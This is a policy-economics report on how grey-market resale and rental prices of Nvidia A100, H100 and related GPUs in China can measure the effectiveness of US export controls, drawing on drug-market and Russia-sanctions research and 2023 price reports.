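# Resale and rental prices of older data-centre GPUs after export restrictions, and what they show about how well the controls work

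## The chips, the export rules and the markets

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Most of these processors come from the American firm Nvidia. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) puts Nvidia's share of the data-centre GPU market above 90%. Chinese companies have continued to buy and rent restricted chips, partly through a grey market, meaning trade inside China outside Nvidia's authorised channels. Traders and journalists have reported prices there, and a few firms now publish rental indices, which are regular reference prices for renting one chip for an hour or one server for a month.

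Chinese chip prices are informative when compared with the world price, which is what a chip costs where anyone may buy it, usually the United States. The price gap is the percentage by which the Chinese price is above the world price (a premium) or below it (a discount). Other things equal, controls that make a chip hard to get should widen the premium. Most of the evidence is about older chips from Nvidia's Ampere generation (the A100 and A800) and Hopper generation (the H100, H800, H20 and H200). The newer Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300, serve as a comparison.

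### Eight chips to a server

A graphics processing unit (GPU) was originally a chip for drawing video-game images, which takes many simple calculations at once. AI also requires many simultaneous calculations, because its core operation is multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia and its rivals build data-centre GPUs to do this work in server rooms, with very fast memory right beside the computing part.

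A large model does not fit into one chip's memory, so engineers split it over several chips, which must then constantly exchange intermediate results. The standard server slot is too slow for this. Nvidia lists the H100's speed as 128 gigabytes per second over that slot and 900 over NVLink, the company's own connection between chips. Nvidia therefore mounts its top chips on a shared board, usually eight together, and server makers build a machine around it. The price of "a server" in a Chinese news report normally covers all eight GPUs plus ordinary processors, memory and network cards, so dividing it by eight somewhat overstates the price of a chip. Nvidia also sells the A100 and H100 as plug-in cards, but the price of a single card is a poor guide to the price of a board-mounted chip.

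Nvidia's headline computing rates need to be halved before comparison. For the H100, Nvidia lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which the chip reaches only if half the numbers in the calculation are zeros. Otherwise the rate is 1,979, the same as SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* lists for the H200. The table uses rates that don't assume these zeros. Its A100 row comes from Nvidia (2021), and the H200's memory and link figures come from Nvidia's product page. For Blackwell, Nvidia publishes totals for eight-chip boards, so the last two rows are those totals divided by eight, and their memory sizes are approximate.

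| Chip | Generation, year | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | Memory (GB) | Links to other chips (GB/s) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Ampere, 2020 | 624 | 40 or 80 | 600 | 0.3 |
| H100 | Hopper, 2022 | 1,979 | 80 | 900 | 1 |
| H200 | Hopper, 2024 | 1,979 | 141 | 900 | 1 |
| B200 | Blackwell, 2024 | 4,500 | about 180 | 1,800 | 2.3 |
| B300 | Blackwell Ultra, 2025 | 4,500 | about 270 | 1,800 | 2.3 |

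The last column expresses each chip as the number of H100s with the same peak 8-bit rate. This unit is useful for adding up different chips but much less useful for predicting their prices. An H200 counts the same as an H100 although it has 76% more memory, and memory often limits how fast a finished model can answer its users. The unit also gives the B300 no credit for 4-bit arithmetic, which it does very fast and Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200 cannot do at all. The US government's measure gives full credit for 4-bit arithmetic, and on that measure Del Sozzo and colleagues rate the B300 at 3.54 times an H200. The Institute for Progress (2025) preferred the 8-bit comparison in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, arguing that AI companies were not yet using 4-bit arithmetic at scale. The Institute is a US think tank that argues for tight controls, but its choice here makes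 the older chips look better and the case for selling them look more serious. If 4-bit work spreads, the column's 2.3 for the B300 is a low figure.

### The limits, and the chips built to stay under them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules. It measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, using the number format that gives the highest result. The A100's TPP is 624 × 8, or 4,992, and the H100's is 15,832.

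In October 2022 BIS set two limits, and a chip needed a licence for China only if it reached both: a TPP of 4,800, and links that carry 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. The A100 was just over the first limit and exactly at the second. Nvidia kept the computing rate the same and slowed the links to 400 gigabytes per second, first in the A800 and then in the H800. The slower links made almost no difference to a buyer who used one chip by itself. They slowed work that used many chips on one model, but good engineering could reduce the loss. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on a few thousand H800s and reworked its software to make up for the slow links.

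BIS closed this route a year later. It dropped the link test, as Mondaq's *Overview Of BIS's Interim Final Rules, Export Controls For Advanced Computing* (2023) explains, so the A800 and H800 were now controlled on computing rate alone. It also added a limit on performance density, TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop firms from getting round the rule with many small chips. Under the new thresholds, given in Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023), chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more are controlled whatever their size. Chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 are controlled from a density of 1.6, and those between 1,600 and 2,400 from a density of 3.2.

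Nvidia built the H20 to fit into the last of these bands. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, 32 below the 2,400 line. Dividing that by the area of Hopper's large die, about 814 square millimetres, gives a density of 2.9. The H20 has only about 15% of an H100's computing rate, but Nvidia kept its memory fast, and the Institute for Progress rates it as highly competitive for its price in some kinds of inference, the running of finished models. H100 rents therefore cannot be estimated by scaling up H20 rents in proportion to computing rate.

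### The measures by date

Prices can respond to changes in what companies may export, or to enforcement (prosecutions, inspections, seizures), which changes the risk of breaking the rules. All but one of the entries below are changes to the rules or to licensing policy.

- 7 October 2022: BIS issues its first rule on AI chips, which bars unlicensed sales of the A100 and H100 to China.
- 17 October 2023: BIS extends the ban to the A800 and H800.
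- April 2025: the US government requires a licence for the H20.
- July 2025: the Trump administration announces that it will grant H20 licences.
- December 2025: the administration approves sales of the H200 on conditions, which BIS puts into a rule on 13 January 2026.
- March 2026: US prosecutors bring the Supermicro case, over the alleged diversion to China of servers from the American maker of that name. Diversion means sending a lawfully bought chip on to a buyer or country barred from receiving it.
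- 16 November 2026: BIS releases a rule on overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies, in force from 19 November.

BIS dates the first two rules to October 2022 and October 2023, but the market had other dates to react to. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (Xing, 2025) reports that Nvidia disclosed the ban on the A100 and H100 in August 2022, well before the general rule. Parts of that rule took effect only on 21 October, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022). Most of the new provisions in 2023 took effect on 17 November, a month after BIS announced them, but Nvidia told investors in October that the ban now covered the A800 and H800. Anyone linking a price rise to one of these rules should say which date they used.

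The July 2025 reversal was partial. The H20 still required a licence, and in December the Institute for Progress described the approved quantities as limited. By then Chinese regulators had also banned H20 imports, apparently to push buyers towards domestic chips.

The H200 approval came with more conditions, which Tang and Tran (2026) list in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology. Exports to China may not exceed half the volume that goes to users in the United States, and applicants must certify that American orders will not be materially delayed. The chips must pass through a US testing laboratory, which lets Washington collect a 25% tariff. The exporter must also identify the final users and restrict resale. The resale restriction matters for prices because a licensed H200 cannot lawfully supply the resale market in China. Tang and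 Tran doubt that anyone can audit these promises once the chips are in the country, which seems fair, since American officials have little access to Chinese data centres.

The list does not include the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration published in January 2025. BIS announced that May that it would not enforce it, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinds it.

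Exporting a restricted Nvidia chip to China without a licence breaks US law, but buying one inside China is not an offence under Chinese law. Since 2023 the US licence requirement has also covered transfers within China, so a sale between two firms in Shenzhen formally needs US permission, though US officials can hardly police it. The legal risk therefore falls mostly on the people who bring chips across the border. The Chinese authorities steer demand, however. Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing has approved some foreign chips only for firms that also buy domestic ones, in a ratio of 70 to 30.

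### Resale and rental

New servers go from Nvidia's partners, such as Supermicro and Dell, to cloud companies, AI laboratories and other large users. The secondary market covers everything after that first sale. In the United States the sellers are mostly owners replacing their machines and brokers who buy, test and resell used servers. Tang and Tran note that American data centres are already retiring H200s. In China the resellers of restricted chips are traders and distributors who deal privately. They publish no sales records, and the resale prices reported in the press mostly come from traders and may be asking prices that nobody paid.

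Renting is the larger business in many places, because few companies want to own a server that needs special power and cooling. Customers can rent from the big general cloud companies, from specialists that offer only GPUs, or through websites where small owners list spare machines. Chinese customers can rent at home, from operators who bought their servers before a ban or through the grey market, or they can rent abroad. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) confirms that before November 2026 Chinese companies were able to use restricted chips remotely in data centres outside China, including in South-East Asia. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports an Institute for Progress estimate that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. This is a projection that Singh took from another newspaper, so it is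 only a rough guide to the scale.

Providers rent out the same chip in three ways. On-demand customers pay the list price and can start and stop at will; Spheron, a provider, advertises H100s by the minute with no contract on its page *NVIDIA H100 Specs*. Spot rental is discounted spare capacity that the provider can take back at short notice, so it suits work that can stop and resume. Reserved customers commit for months or years, often paying some money up front, in exchange for a lower rate and guaranteed access to the machines.

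Differences in how rents are quoted can create an apparent price gap where none exists. Suppose a Chinese operator quotes a monthly rent for an eight-chip server, while an American index tracks on-demand prices per chip per hour. Dividing the monthly rent by 5,840 (eight chips times about 730 hours) gives an hourly price per chip. But the Chinese price still includes a discount for commitment that the American one lacks, so renting in China will look cheaper than it is.

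Older chips normally lose value because newer ones do more work for the money. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit computing rate of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled every 1.43 years between 2007 and 2025, while release prices doubled only every 5.03 years. These rates imply that the computing a dollar bought doubled about every two years, so a used chip that competed on computing alone would have to lose half its price in that time.

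Actual rents fall a little more gently with chip age. The Institute for Progress collected median cloud rents for eight-GPU servers in late 2025, which work out to $41.24 an hour for the B300, $35.40 for the B200, $22.58 for the H200, $11.00 for the A100 and $3.76 for the V100, a chip from 2017. The B300 came out eight years after the V100 and rents for eleven times as much, so rent halves with roughly every 2.3 years of age. Older machines still cost more for the work they do. Per thousand trillion 8-bit operations per second, an A100 server costs about $2.20 an hour, against $1.43 for an H200 server and $1.15 for a B300 server. Presumably many customers have jobs too small to fill a newer machine. Because these medians all come from a single period, they compare chips of different ages but cannot show how quickly the rent of any one chip fell.

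Electricity costs give owners little reason to retire old chips. An A100 server draws at most 6.5 kilowatts, which costs 65 cents an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, while the server rents for $11 an hour. Its owner can profit from running it long after the leading laboratories have moved to newer chips, which the Institute for Progress estimates they have tended to do after about four years. That period will probably shorten, because Nvidia now releases a new generation about once a year instead of every two or three years, and Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, is already ramping up to full production. On this pattern, A100s and H100s should have become cheaper each year after 2022, in China and elsewhere, with or without export rules, so even a Chinese price that held steady for a year would need explaining.

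## What a price gap can measure

Traders buy goods where they are cheap and sell them where they are expensive, which normally keeps prices in different countries close together. A lasting premium on a chip in China therefore suggests that moving it there is expensive or risky. Economists have long studied illegal drugs this way, and since 2022 they have applied similar reasoning to the goods Russia imports despite Western export controls.

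### The cost of the last chip

Suppose that anyone with some money and a few contacts can start bringing restricted servers into China. A trader pays the world price for each server, plus handling costs such as freight, middlemen and a detour through a third country. Officials seize some shipments. Courts punish some traders, and a sensible trader counts the expected penalty (the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it) as one more cost. If the Chinese price more than covers all this, new traders join in and push it down. If it does not, some give up and the price rises. It settles at:

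price in China = (world price + handling cost + expected penalty) / (1 − share of shipments lost)

The division is needed because sales of the servers that arrive must also cover the cost of those that don't. In *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices*, Caulkins and Reuter (2010) explain that if police seize a third of a drug, dealers must ship 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram that users consume.

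Suppose, for illustration, that a server has a world price of $550,000, a handling cost of $50,000, an expected penalty of $50,000 and a 10% chance of loss. The first three amounts add up to $650,000, and dividing by 0.9 to account for losses gives about $722,000, a gap of 31%. Of the $172,000 above the world price, $72,000 covers lost shipments.

An expected penalty of $50,000 could be a one-in-ten chance of a $500,000 penalty. A trader whose server gets through then makes $122,000, while one who gets caught loses $1.1 million, counting the $600,000 already spent and the penalty. The profits from nine successes offset the loss from one failure, so the average profit is zero. Reports of smugglers making a lot of money are therefore compatible with free entry, because only the successful ones have profits to show.

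The formula comes from Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), who derived it for drugs in *The Market for Illegal Goods*. In their version, traders also spend money on avoiding detection, up to the point where another dollar of precautions saves only a dollar of losses and penalties. A low seizure rate can therefore mean lax enforcement or heavy spending on precautions. The price includes traders' costs in both cases, which is one advantage it has over a count of seizures.

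Small changes in risk have large effects on the price gap. If the chance of loss in the example doubles to 20%, the expected penalty also doubles and the price rises to $875,000, a gap of 59%.

The percentage gap also depends on the world price. If handling and penalties cost the same for every server, a server worth $200,000 abroad would sell for $333,000 in China, a gap of 67%, even though the trader ran the same risk as with the more expensive server. If those costs rise in proportion to value, the gap is 31% for both. Drug researchers have debated a similar question, whether a rise in the import price raises the street price by a fixed sum or by a percentage, and Caulkins and Reuter consider it unsettled. Freight probably depends on the server's size and weight, and a middleman's cut on its value. A larger percentage gap on an A100 server than on a B300 server therefore does not show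 that the A100 is harder to smuggle, and it is safer to follow one chip over time.

Traders' costs also differ. One with a cooperative distributor may spend $30,000 on handling, while another spends $120,000. Both sell at the going price, which has to cover the costs of the highest-cost trader still making sales. The gap therefore measures that trader's cost of evading the control, not the number of chips sold. A 31% gap is consistent with a hundred smuggled servers or ten thousand.

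Whether a prosecution raises prices should depend on which supplier it targets. Becker and colleagues conclude that extra pressure on marginal suppliers, who barely cover their costs, raises the price, while extra pressure on efficient ones mostly reduces their profits. Putting a large, cheap supplier out of business should also raise the price, since its customers must then turn to more expensive routes.

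All of this assumes that new dealers can freely enter the grey market. If a few dealers controlled it, the price would include a margin on top of cost, and the gap would overstate the cost of evading the controls.

### What happened to drug prices

Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman argued in 1986 that drug dealers charge for the risk of prison much as deep-sea divers charge for dangerous work. Revisiting the argument in 2010, Caulkins and Reuter put the price of a kilogram of cocaine at about $15,000 in Miami, against an export price below $1,500, although a courier firm would carry a kilogram of something legal from Bogotá for less than $50. In their breakdown of the 1990 retail price, the drug's wholesale cost in Colombia accounts for 1%, compensation for the risk of prison for 24% and compensation for the risk of violence for 33%. The markup on chips is much smaller. In the example above,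 the world price is about three quarters of the Chinese price.

Prohibition clearly keeps drug prices high, but adding more enforcement seems to have done little to raise them. Caulkins and Reuter think it plausible that an American cocaine seller's risk of prison was more than five times higher in 2005 than in 1985, yet the price, adjusted for purity and inflation, had fallen to a quarter of its earlier level. They suggest that sellers found better routes as the market grew, and that the risk of violence, which dealers also build into their prices, probably declined. Sellers may take years to notice that the risks have changed. The risk per sale also falls when the market grows faster than enforcement. If sales rise tenfold and policing fivefold, the risk on each kilogram halves. Likewise, if an export agency has a fixed number of inspectors, the risk on each smuggled GPU falls as smuggling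 grows.

Caulkins and Reuter cite one estimate that drug prices would have fallen even further without the extra policing. However, the 2014 review *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?* reports little evidence that raising the risk of arrest, prison or seizure raises prices, and notes that the studies are few and have serious methodological problems.

Given this record, one would expect an export rule to move Chinese chip prices more than a prosecution does. But the analogy is imperfect, because cocaine comes from many farmers and small laboratories, while nearly all the restricted chips come from one company and pass through a limited number of server makers. Enforcement is more likely to work when there are few suppliers. Caulkins and Reuter find it credible that the American supply of LSD dried up around 2001 because the authorities had imprisoned a few key producers.

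Illegal drug prices have risen sharply during sudden shortages. The average price of cocaine in the United States rose 24% from 1989 to 1990, and methamphetamine rose 59% from 1994 to 1995. Heroin in Australia tripled in price in 2001 and was still at twice its old level in 2003. Most such spikes faded within a year or two as suppliers adapted. Annual averages can also hide how high prices went, since the cocaine increase was between 50% and 100% at its peak. The price of a chip a month after a new rule could therefore overstate the rule's lasting effect, while a yearly average could understate its peak effect.

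Seizures alone rarely caused these shortages, because suppliers can usually replace lost drugs at wholesale cost. In 2000 police seized about 100 kilograms of heroin in Vancouver, and researchers detected no change in the local market over the next 30 days. The investigation then led police to a front company, which they dismantled that October, and some observers think this started the Australian shortage. The same question applies to any seizure of chips: whether it closed a route or only removed one shipment.

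### From price to quantity

The effect of a higher price on purchases depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity is constant, purchases are proportional to the price raised to the power of minus the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the price cuts purchases by about 29%, because 2 to the power of −0.5 is about 0.71.

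| Elasticity | Purchases if the price doubles | Total spending if the price doubles | Purchases at a 31% price gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −29% | +41% | −13% |
| 1 | −50% | no change | −24% |
| 1.5 | −65% | −29% | −34% |

The same gap could mean that China buys either an eighth or a third fewer chips than it would at the world price. When demand is inelastic, a control also raises Chinese buyers' total spending, so the control may be working even if the grey market's revenue is growing.

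Becker and colleagues say that estimates of the price elasticity of demand for drugs centre on about one half, but warn that none are reliable. Demand usually responds more to price over time. Studies of colonial opium markets cited by Caulkins and Reuter give short-run and long-run elasticities of 0.70 and about 1 for the Dutch East Indies, and 0.48 and 1.38 for Taiwan.

Any estimate of the price elasticity of demand for AI chips in China is a guess. A laboratory that has written its training software for Nvidia chips will pay a lot before it switches. A company running finished models has more alternatives, such as Huawei's chips or a rented server in Malaysia, so its demand is more elastic. As those alternatives improve, a given price gap should deter more purchases than it did in 2022.

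Knowing the direction of both price and quantity is more useful than knowing either one alone.

| | Quantity rises | Quantity falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Price rises** | Demand grew, for example because more firms are building AI models | Supply tightened, for example after a new rule or more seizures |
| **Price falls** | Supply eased, for example through licences or easier smuggling | Demand fell, for example because Chinese chips improved or Beijing discouraged foreign ones |

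Each box gives the stronger influence, but two can act at once. For example, a new rule during an AI boom could raise the price a lot and leave the quantity unchanged. The larger difficulty in practice is that reporters can collect Chinese chip prices, but nobody publishes the number of smuggled chips. Without that number, a price rise could fit any box in the top row.

The price formula has no term for demand. If any number of traders can bring in servers at the same cost, stronger demand brings in more servers without raising the price. Demand raises the price only when extra supply costs more than existing supply, or while traders are still catching up. A price jump in the first weeks after a rule is therefore weak evidence of the long-run cost of evasion.

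Restricting one chip can also raise demand for another. When the US government required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, it cut off a chip that Chinese firms had been able to buy lawfully. The research organisation Epoch AI notes that this increased the incentive to smuggle. Smuggling an H100 was no riskier than in March, but more firms had a reason to want one.

### Rents, old stock and substitutes

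Much of the price evidence, especially for 2026, consists of rents. In a steady market a rent covers three costs of ownership:

yearly rent = purchase price × (interest rate + expected yearly loss of value) + running costs

Suppose an eight-chip server costs $300,000, the owner pays 10% interest a year, and the machine loses 30% of its value each year, roughly the pace at which newer chips make old ones obsolete. Interest and lost value come to $120,000 a year. Adding $20,000 for electricity, space and staff gives $140,000, or $2.00 per chip per hour if customers rent the server all the time. If it stands idle 30% of the time, the owner must charge $2.85 to cover the same costs.

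Expectations about future prices matter as much as the present price. If a new ban persuades buyers that the server will lose only 10% of its value a year, because replacements will be scarce, they could afford to pay $600,000 for it, twice the earlier price, at the same rent of $140,000 a year. A price spike just after an announcement may therefore reflect what traders expect over the next few years, and rents will rise only if the shortage arrives.

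Rents can also fall far below the cost of ownership. Once a server is in a Chinese data centre, the owner has already paid for it and is better off accepting any rent above running costs than leaving it idle. Running costs in the example are about 29 cents per chip per hour. An American owner in this position could sell the machine abroad, but an owner in China would have to pay to smuggle it again or accept what local customers offer.

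The price formula therefore gives a ceiling, which Chinese prices reach only while chips are coming in. If taking a server out of China costs $50,000, its price there can be anywhere between $500,000 and $722,000 without anyone profiting from moving one in or out. A server that sells for $600,000 in China carries a premium of 9%, but that premium doesn't measure the cost of smuggling, because nobody would smuggle one in at that price. A small gap can mean that evasion is cheap or that China already has enough of that chip.

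Rental prices can be low while import prices are high, as they were for a time after the October 2023 rule, because the two are often prices for different things. A firm that wants a few servers can use whatever machines are idle, but a laboratory training a large model needs thousands of chips in one building with fast links between them. It can't use spare machines scattered across a dozen cities.

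The price of old chips also depends partly on the price of new ones. By peak 8-bit rate, a B300 equals about 2.3 H200s. A buyer who cares only about that rate will pay up to $239,000 for an H200 server when a B300 server costs $550,000. If stricter enforcement raises the Chinese price of the B300 server to $722,000, the same buyer will pay up to $314,000 for the H200 server, 31% more, even though H200s are no harder to get. The comparison leaves out memory and electricity, which matter to real buyers, but the direction of the effect holds. A rise in the price of old chips in China may therefore mean that newer ones have become scarce there, while plentiful new chips would push the price down.

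### Comparing China with elsewhere

The basic test of an export rule is to compare the price change in China with the change elsewhere over the same dates. Suppose a server's price rises 30% in China, from $600,000 to $780,000, and 20% in America, from $500,000 to $600,000. The gap between the two prices has widened from 20% to 30%, and the Chinese price is about 8% higher than if it had risen at the American rate. Only that 8%, not the full 30%, can be attributed to the rule. The comparison removes worldwide influences, such as a chip shortage or a rush of new AI customers, provided they affect both markets equally. This matters most for 2026, when rents rose in many countries at once.

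Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. It requires that the two prices would have moved together without the rule, which one can partly check by seeing whether they moved together before it. It also requires that the rule not affect the comparison market. Rents in Malaysia or Singapore do not meet this condition, because Chinese firms that cannot import chips rent them there.

Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) ran this test on Russia in *Working Around Sanctions*, a study from the French economics institute CEPII, using 11.3 million customs observations from 2020 to June 2024. They compared what each country charged Russia and other buyers for the same product at the same time, before and after the invasion of February 2022. Russia's import prices rose 13% on average, and 22% for goods from countries that imposed no sanctions. Prices for strategic goods from those countries rose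 122%. Strategic goods are items on a European list of parts that Russian weapons need.

Emlinger and Lefebvre's explanation fits the price formula poorly. Transport and insurance account for only 3 percentage points of the average rise. They also found no sign that re-exporting Western goods through third countries raised their prices. Prices of re-exported products rose about 5%, compared with 27% for other products. They conclude that sellers mostly raised their margins once Western competitors had left. If that is right, free entry did not eliminate those margins in more than two years.

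Their evidence for it is indirect, because they never observed a margin and inferred it by ruling out other causes. It also fits the average better than strategic goods, the nearest equivalent to chips. For strategic goods from countries without sanctions, they estimate from regressions that transport and insurance added about 54% and the sellers' own prices about 45%, which compound to the 122%. The cost of getting these goods to Russia therefore mattered at least as much as the margin.

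BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, found that Chinese export prices to Russia rose 87% on average between 2021 and 2024, while prices of similar goods sold elsewhere rose 9%, according to Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*. Prices for Russian buyers therefore rose about 72% relative to prices for other customers. Fortune (2025) reports BOFIT's figures for ball bearings. The value of China's exports to Russia rose 76% and the quantity fell 13%, so the unit price doubled. A higher price with a lower quantity is consistent with tighter supply, and BOFIT concluded that sanctions had limited Russia's access to critical goods. However, the unit price is value divided by quantity, so it also rises if Russian buyers switch to better bearings.

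In the Russian case, branded American chips are the closest parallel to GPUs. Bilousova and colleagues, cited by the trade credit insurer Atradius, found that between 2021 and 2023 the prices Russia paid rose 2.2-fold for Analog Devices components and 2.6-fold for Texas Instruments components. The figures have no comparison group, and chips were in short supply worldwide in 2021 and 2022, so sanctions may not explain the whole increase.

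The size of a price gap can depend heavily on the benchmark. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026), a report from the KSE Institute in Kyiv, follows 50 categories of war-critical goods. In 2025 Russia paid China about four times what China's other customers paid, a premium of about 300%. But the premium on Russia's purchases from all its suppliers, compared with the prices that all importers pay all exporters, was below 50% for most of the war. The second figure is lower because, although Russia buys mainly from China, it gets some of its most valuable categories from other countries at little or no premium.

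Risinger and Hilgenstock warn that their results also depend on how they treat outliers and whether they count goods by the item or by weight. They also found that Russia paid China a premium even in 2021, before the invasion. If Chinese chip prices were already above American ones before October 2022, the later gap overstates the controls' effect, and only the change in the gap is informative. The Russian premium also did not respond immediately when the United States threatened foreign banks with sanctions in December 2023, which resembles the drug researchers' finding about tougher enforcement.

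The Russian studies can also measure quantities, because they have customs data. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Trade Sanctions*, compared sanctioned with unsanctioned imports and found that purchases of sanctioned goods from sanctioning countries fell 55% after the war began. Imports of the same products through friendlier countries rose by nearly 150%, and most of the increase was rerouted goods. Imports of sanctioned products from all countries were down 27% through 2023, so rerouting made up for about half of the loss. Emlinger and Lefebvre used different data and methods and found that other countries had fully replaced the lost supply for 37% of sanctioned products and 73% of strategic ones. Since researchers with national customs records differ this much about quantities, estimates of smuggled chips should have wide margins of error.

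### What can spoil the comparison for chips

Chip prices come from traders, journalists and a few rental firms, not customs offices, so they bring further problems.

- Chinese import bans. When Beijing tells companies not to buy a foreign chip, demand falls and the price may fall with it, which can look as if the American control had weakened. Stricter Chinese customs checks work the other way, since they increase the share of shipments lost.
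- Memory costs. When ordinary memory becomes dearer, new servers cost more everywhere, but a trader's quote in Shenzhen may change within days and an American list price months later. The difference then looks like a wider gap.
- Tax. Chinese quotes may include value-added tax at 13%, while American prices normally leave out sales tax. A 13% gap can arise from this alone.
- Missing warranty. Nvidia does not service smuggled chips, so the buyer takes on the risk of repairs. Becker and colleagues count such burdens separately from the money price, as part of the full cost to the user. A server that sells in China at the world price without a warranty is really dearer there.
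- Fake listings. Some sellers advertise chips they do not have, or quote a low price to attract inquiries. Several independent quotes for the same model in the same week are worth more than one dramatic figure.
- Mismatched contracts. Chinese monthly rents include a commitment discount that American on-demand rates lack.

Some of these errors, if they stay constant, distort the size of the gap but not its change from month to month. A 13% tax is one example, unless traders start quoting prices without it. Memory costs and import bans are harder to correct for because they change, sometimes in the same weeks as American rules. The best way to limit these errors is to compare prices for the same model on the same terms for several months before and after each rule change, but few published Chinese price reports are detailed enough for that.

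## 2022 to 2023: the first ban

Most of the price evidence from the first ban comes from *Inside China's underground market for high-end Nvidia AI chips*, a Reuters investigation by Ye, Kirton and Lin from June 2023, eight months after the October rule. Two sellers in Huaqiangbei, Shenzhen's electronics district, quoted the reporters $20,000 (about 143,000 yuan) per A100, double the usual price.

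Ten sellers in Hong Kong and mainland China told Reuters that small numbers of A100s were easy to get, but only one could also supply H100s. Their customers were mostly app developers, start-ups, researchers and gamers. Two sellers quoted a Hong Kong start-up that wanted two to four cards HK$150,000 (about 137,000 yuan, or $19,150) per card, with no warranty or support. A university department in Hong Kong had bought four A100s, and one of its lecturers had heard of H100s for sale in packs of eight.

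The evidence for the doubled price is therefore the asking prices of at most four sellers, and the article gives no price that a buyer paid. The quotes from the two cities are close, however. Hong Kong has no value-added tax, so tax probably explains little of the markup.

The sellers said they bought surplus stock left over from Nvidia's large shipments to American firms, or imported chips through companies registered in places such as India, Taiwan and Singapore. But Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, point out that other sellers may have been offering A100s that entered China lawfully before the ban. They cite an estimate of 40,000 to 50,000 A100s in the country in May 2023, most of them lawful imports. The price of a lawfully imported chip reflects its scarcity but includes no smuggling costs.

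### Twice which price?

Reuters gave no source for the usual price of $10,000, but other estimates from the period are similar. TechRadar's *Top Nvidia graphics cards are on eBay now* put the A100 at about that price in April 2023. ServeTheHome's *ChatGPT Hardware a Look at 8x NVIDIA A100 Powering the Tool* gave $10,000 or more per chip, with complete eight-chip servers starting at around $100,000.

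By June this reference price was probably too low. According to KOC's *期待 NVIDIA 遊戲顯卡繼續跌價*, an article on a Taiwanese hardware site, the A100's price began to rise in December 2022 and was up 37.5% by mid-April, to about 103,000 yuan ($15,000). The A800 had risen 20%, to about 83,000 yuan ($12,000). These figures imply December prices of about $10,900 for the A100 and $10,000 for the A800. The A100 kept rising into the summer, and 李 (2023), in *英伟达*, an article in the trade paper China Electronics News, put its total gain since December at 68.75%.

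If these figures are right, the A100 was still selling close to its usual price two months after the October rule. The price rose sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November and companies worldwide began looking for chips. The ban may have made the rise steeper in China by limiting A100 imports as demand grew. But neither article specifies which market its prices come from, so their figures don't show how much of the rise was due to the ban rather than the worldwide boom.

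The boom raised prices outside China. 李 explains that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, could make enough processors but was short of capacity for packaging, the step that mounts a processor and its fast memory side by side on a piece of silicon. The shortage hit the H100 hardest. *GPU Shortage Intensifies* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that the chip would stay sold out into 2024, and reports that H100s that originally retailed for around $33,000 were selling second-hand on eBay for $40,000 to $51,000.

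One Chinese price for the H100 was unremarkable compared with these. Grunewald and Aird cite a Chinese video from June 2023 that shows four H100s "worth 1.2 million yuan", or 300,000 yuan ($42,000) each. They calculate a premium of 25% over a retail price of $35,000, although their figures give 20%. The price was no higher than on eBay. The valuation comes from the video's title, so it deserves little weight. Even if it was accurate, a price close to the American one would not show that many H100s were reaching China, because nine of the ten sellers who spoke to Reuters had none to offer.

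No comparable price series exists for the A100 outside China, but the H100 gives an idea of how much the shortage could raise prices. Second-hand H100s cost 21% to 55% more than their original retail price. If A100s outside China carried the same markup, they cost between $12,100 and $15,500, and the Chinese quotes of $20,000 were 29% to 65% above that, rather than 100% above the original retail price. The true gap may have been larger, since A100s were probably easier to find than H100s. Grunewald and Aird heard claims that Nvidia was making more A100s than it could sell, though they concluded that the chip was in short supply.

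### The lawful alternative

Large Chinese companies had little need to buy in Huaqiangbei, because Nvidia could still sell them the A800 and H800. Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba ordered about 100,000 A800s for delivery in 2023 for $1 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited by Malay Mail (2023). They also ordered $4 billion worth of GPUs for 2024. The A800 order works out at about $10,000 (72,000 yuan) a chip, the usual price of an A100 outside China.

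Nvidia warned in September 2022 that the ban could cost it $400 million in sales in a single quarter if Chinese customers refused the substitutes. The customers accepted them, and in August 2023 Nvidia told investors that China was still providing 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue, its historical range (Insider Monkey, *NVIDIA Corporation (NASDAQ:NVDA) Q2 2024 Earnings Call Transcript August 23, 2023*).

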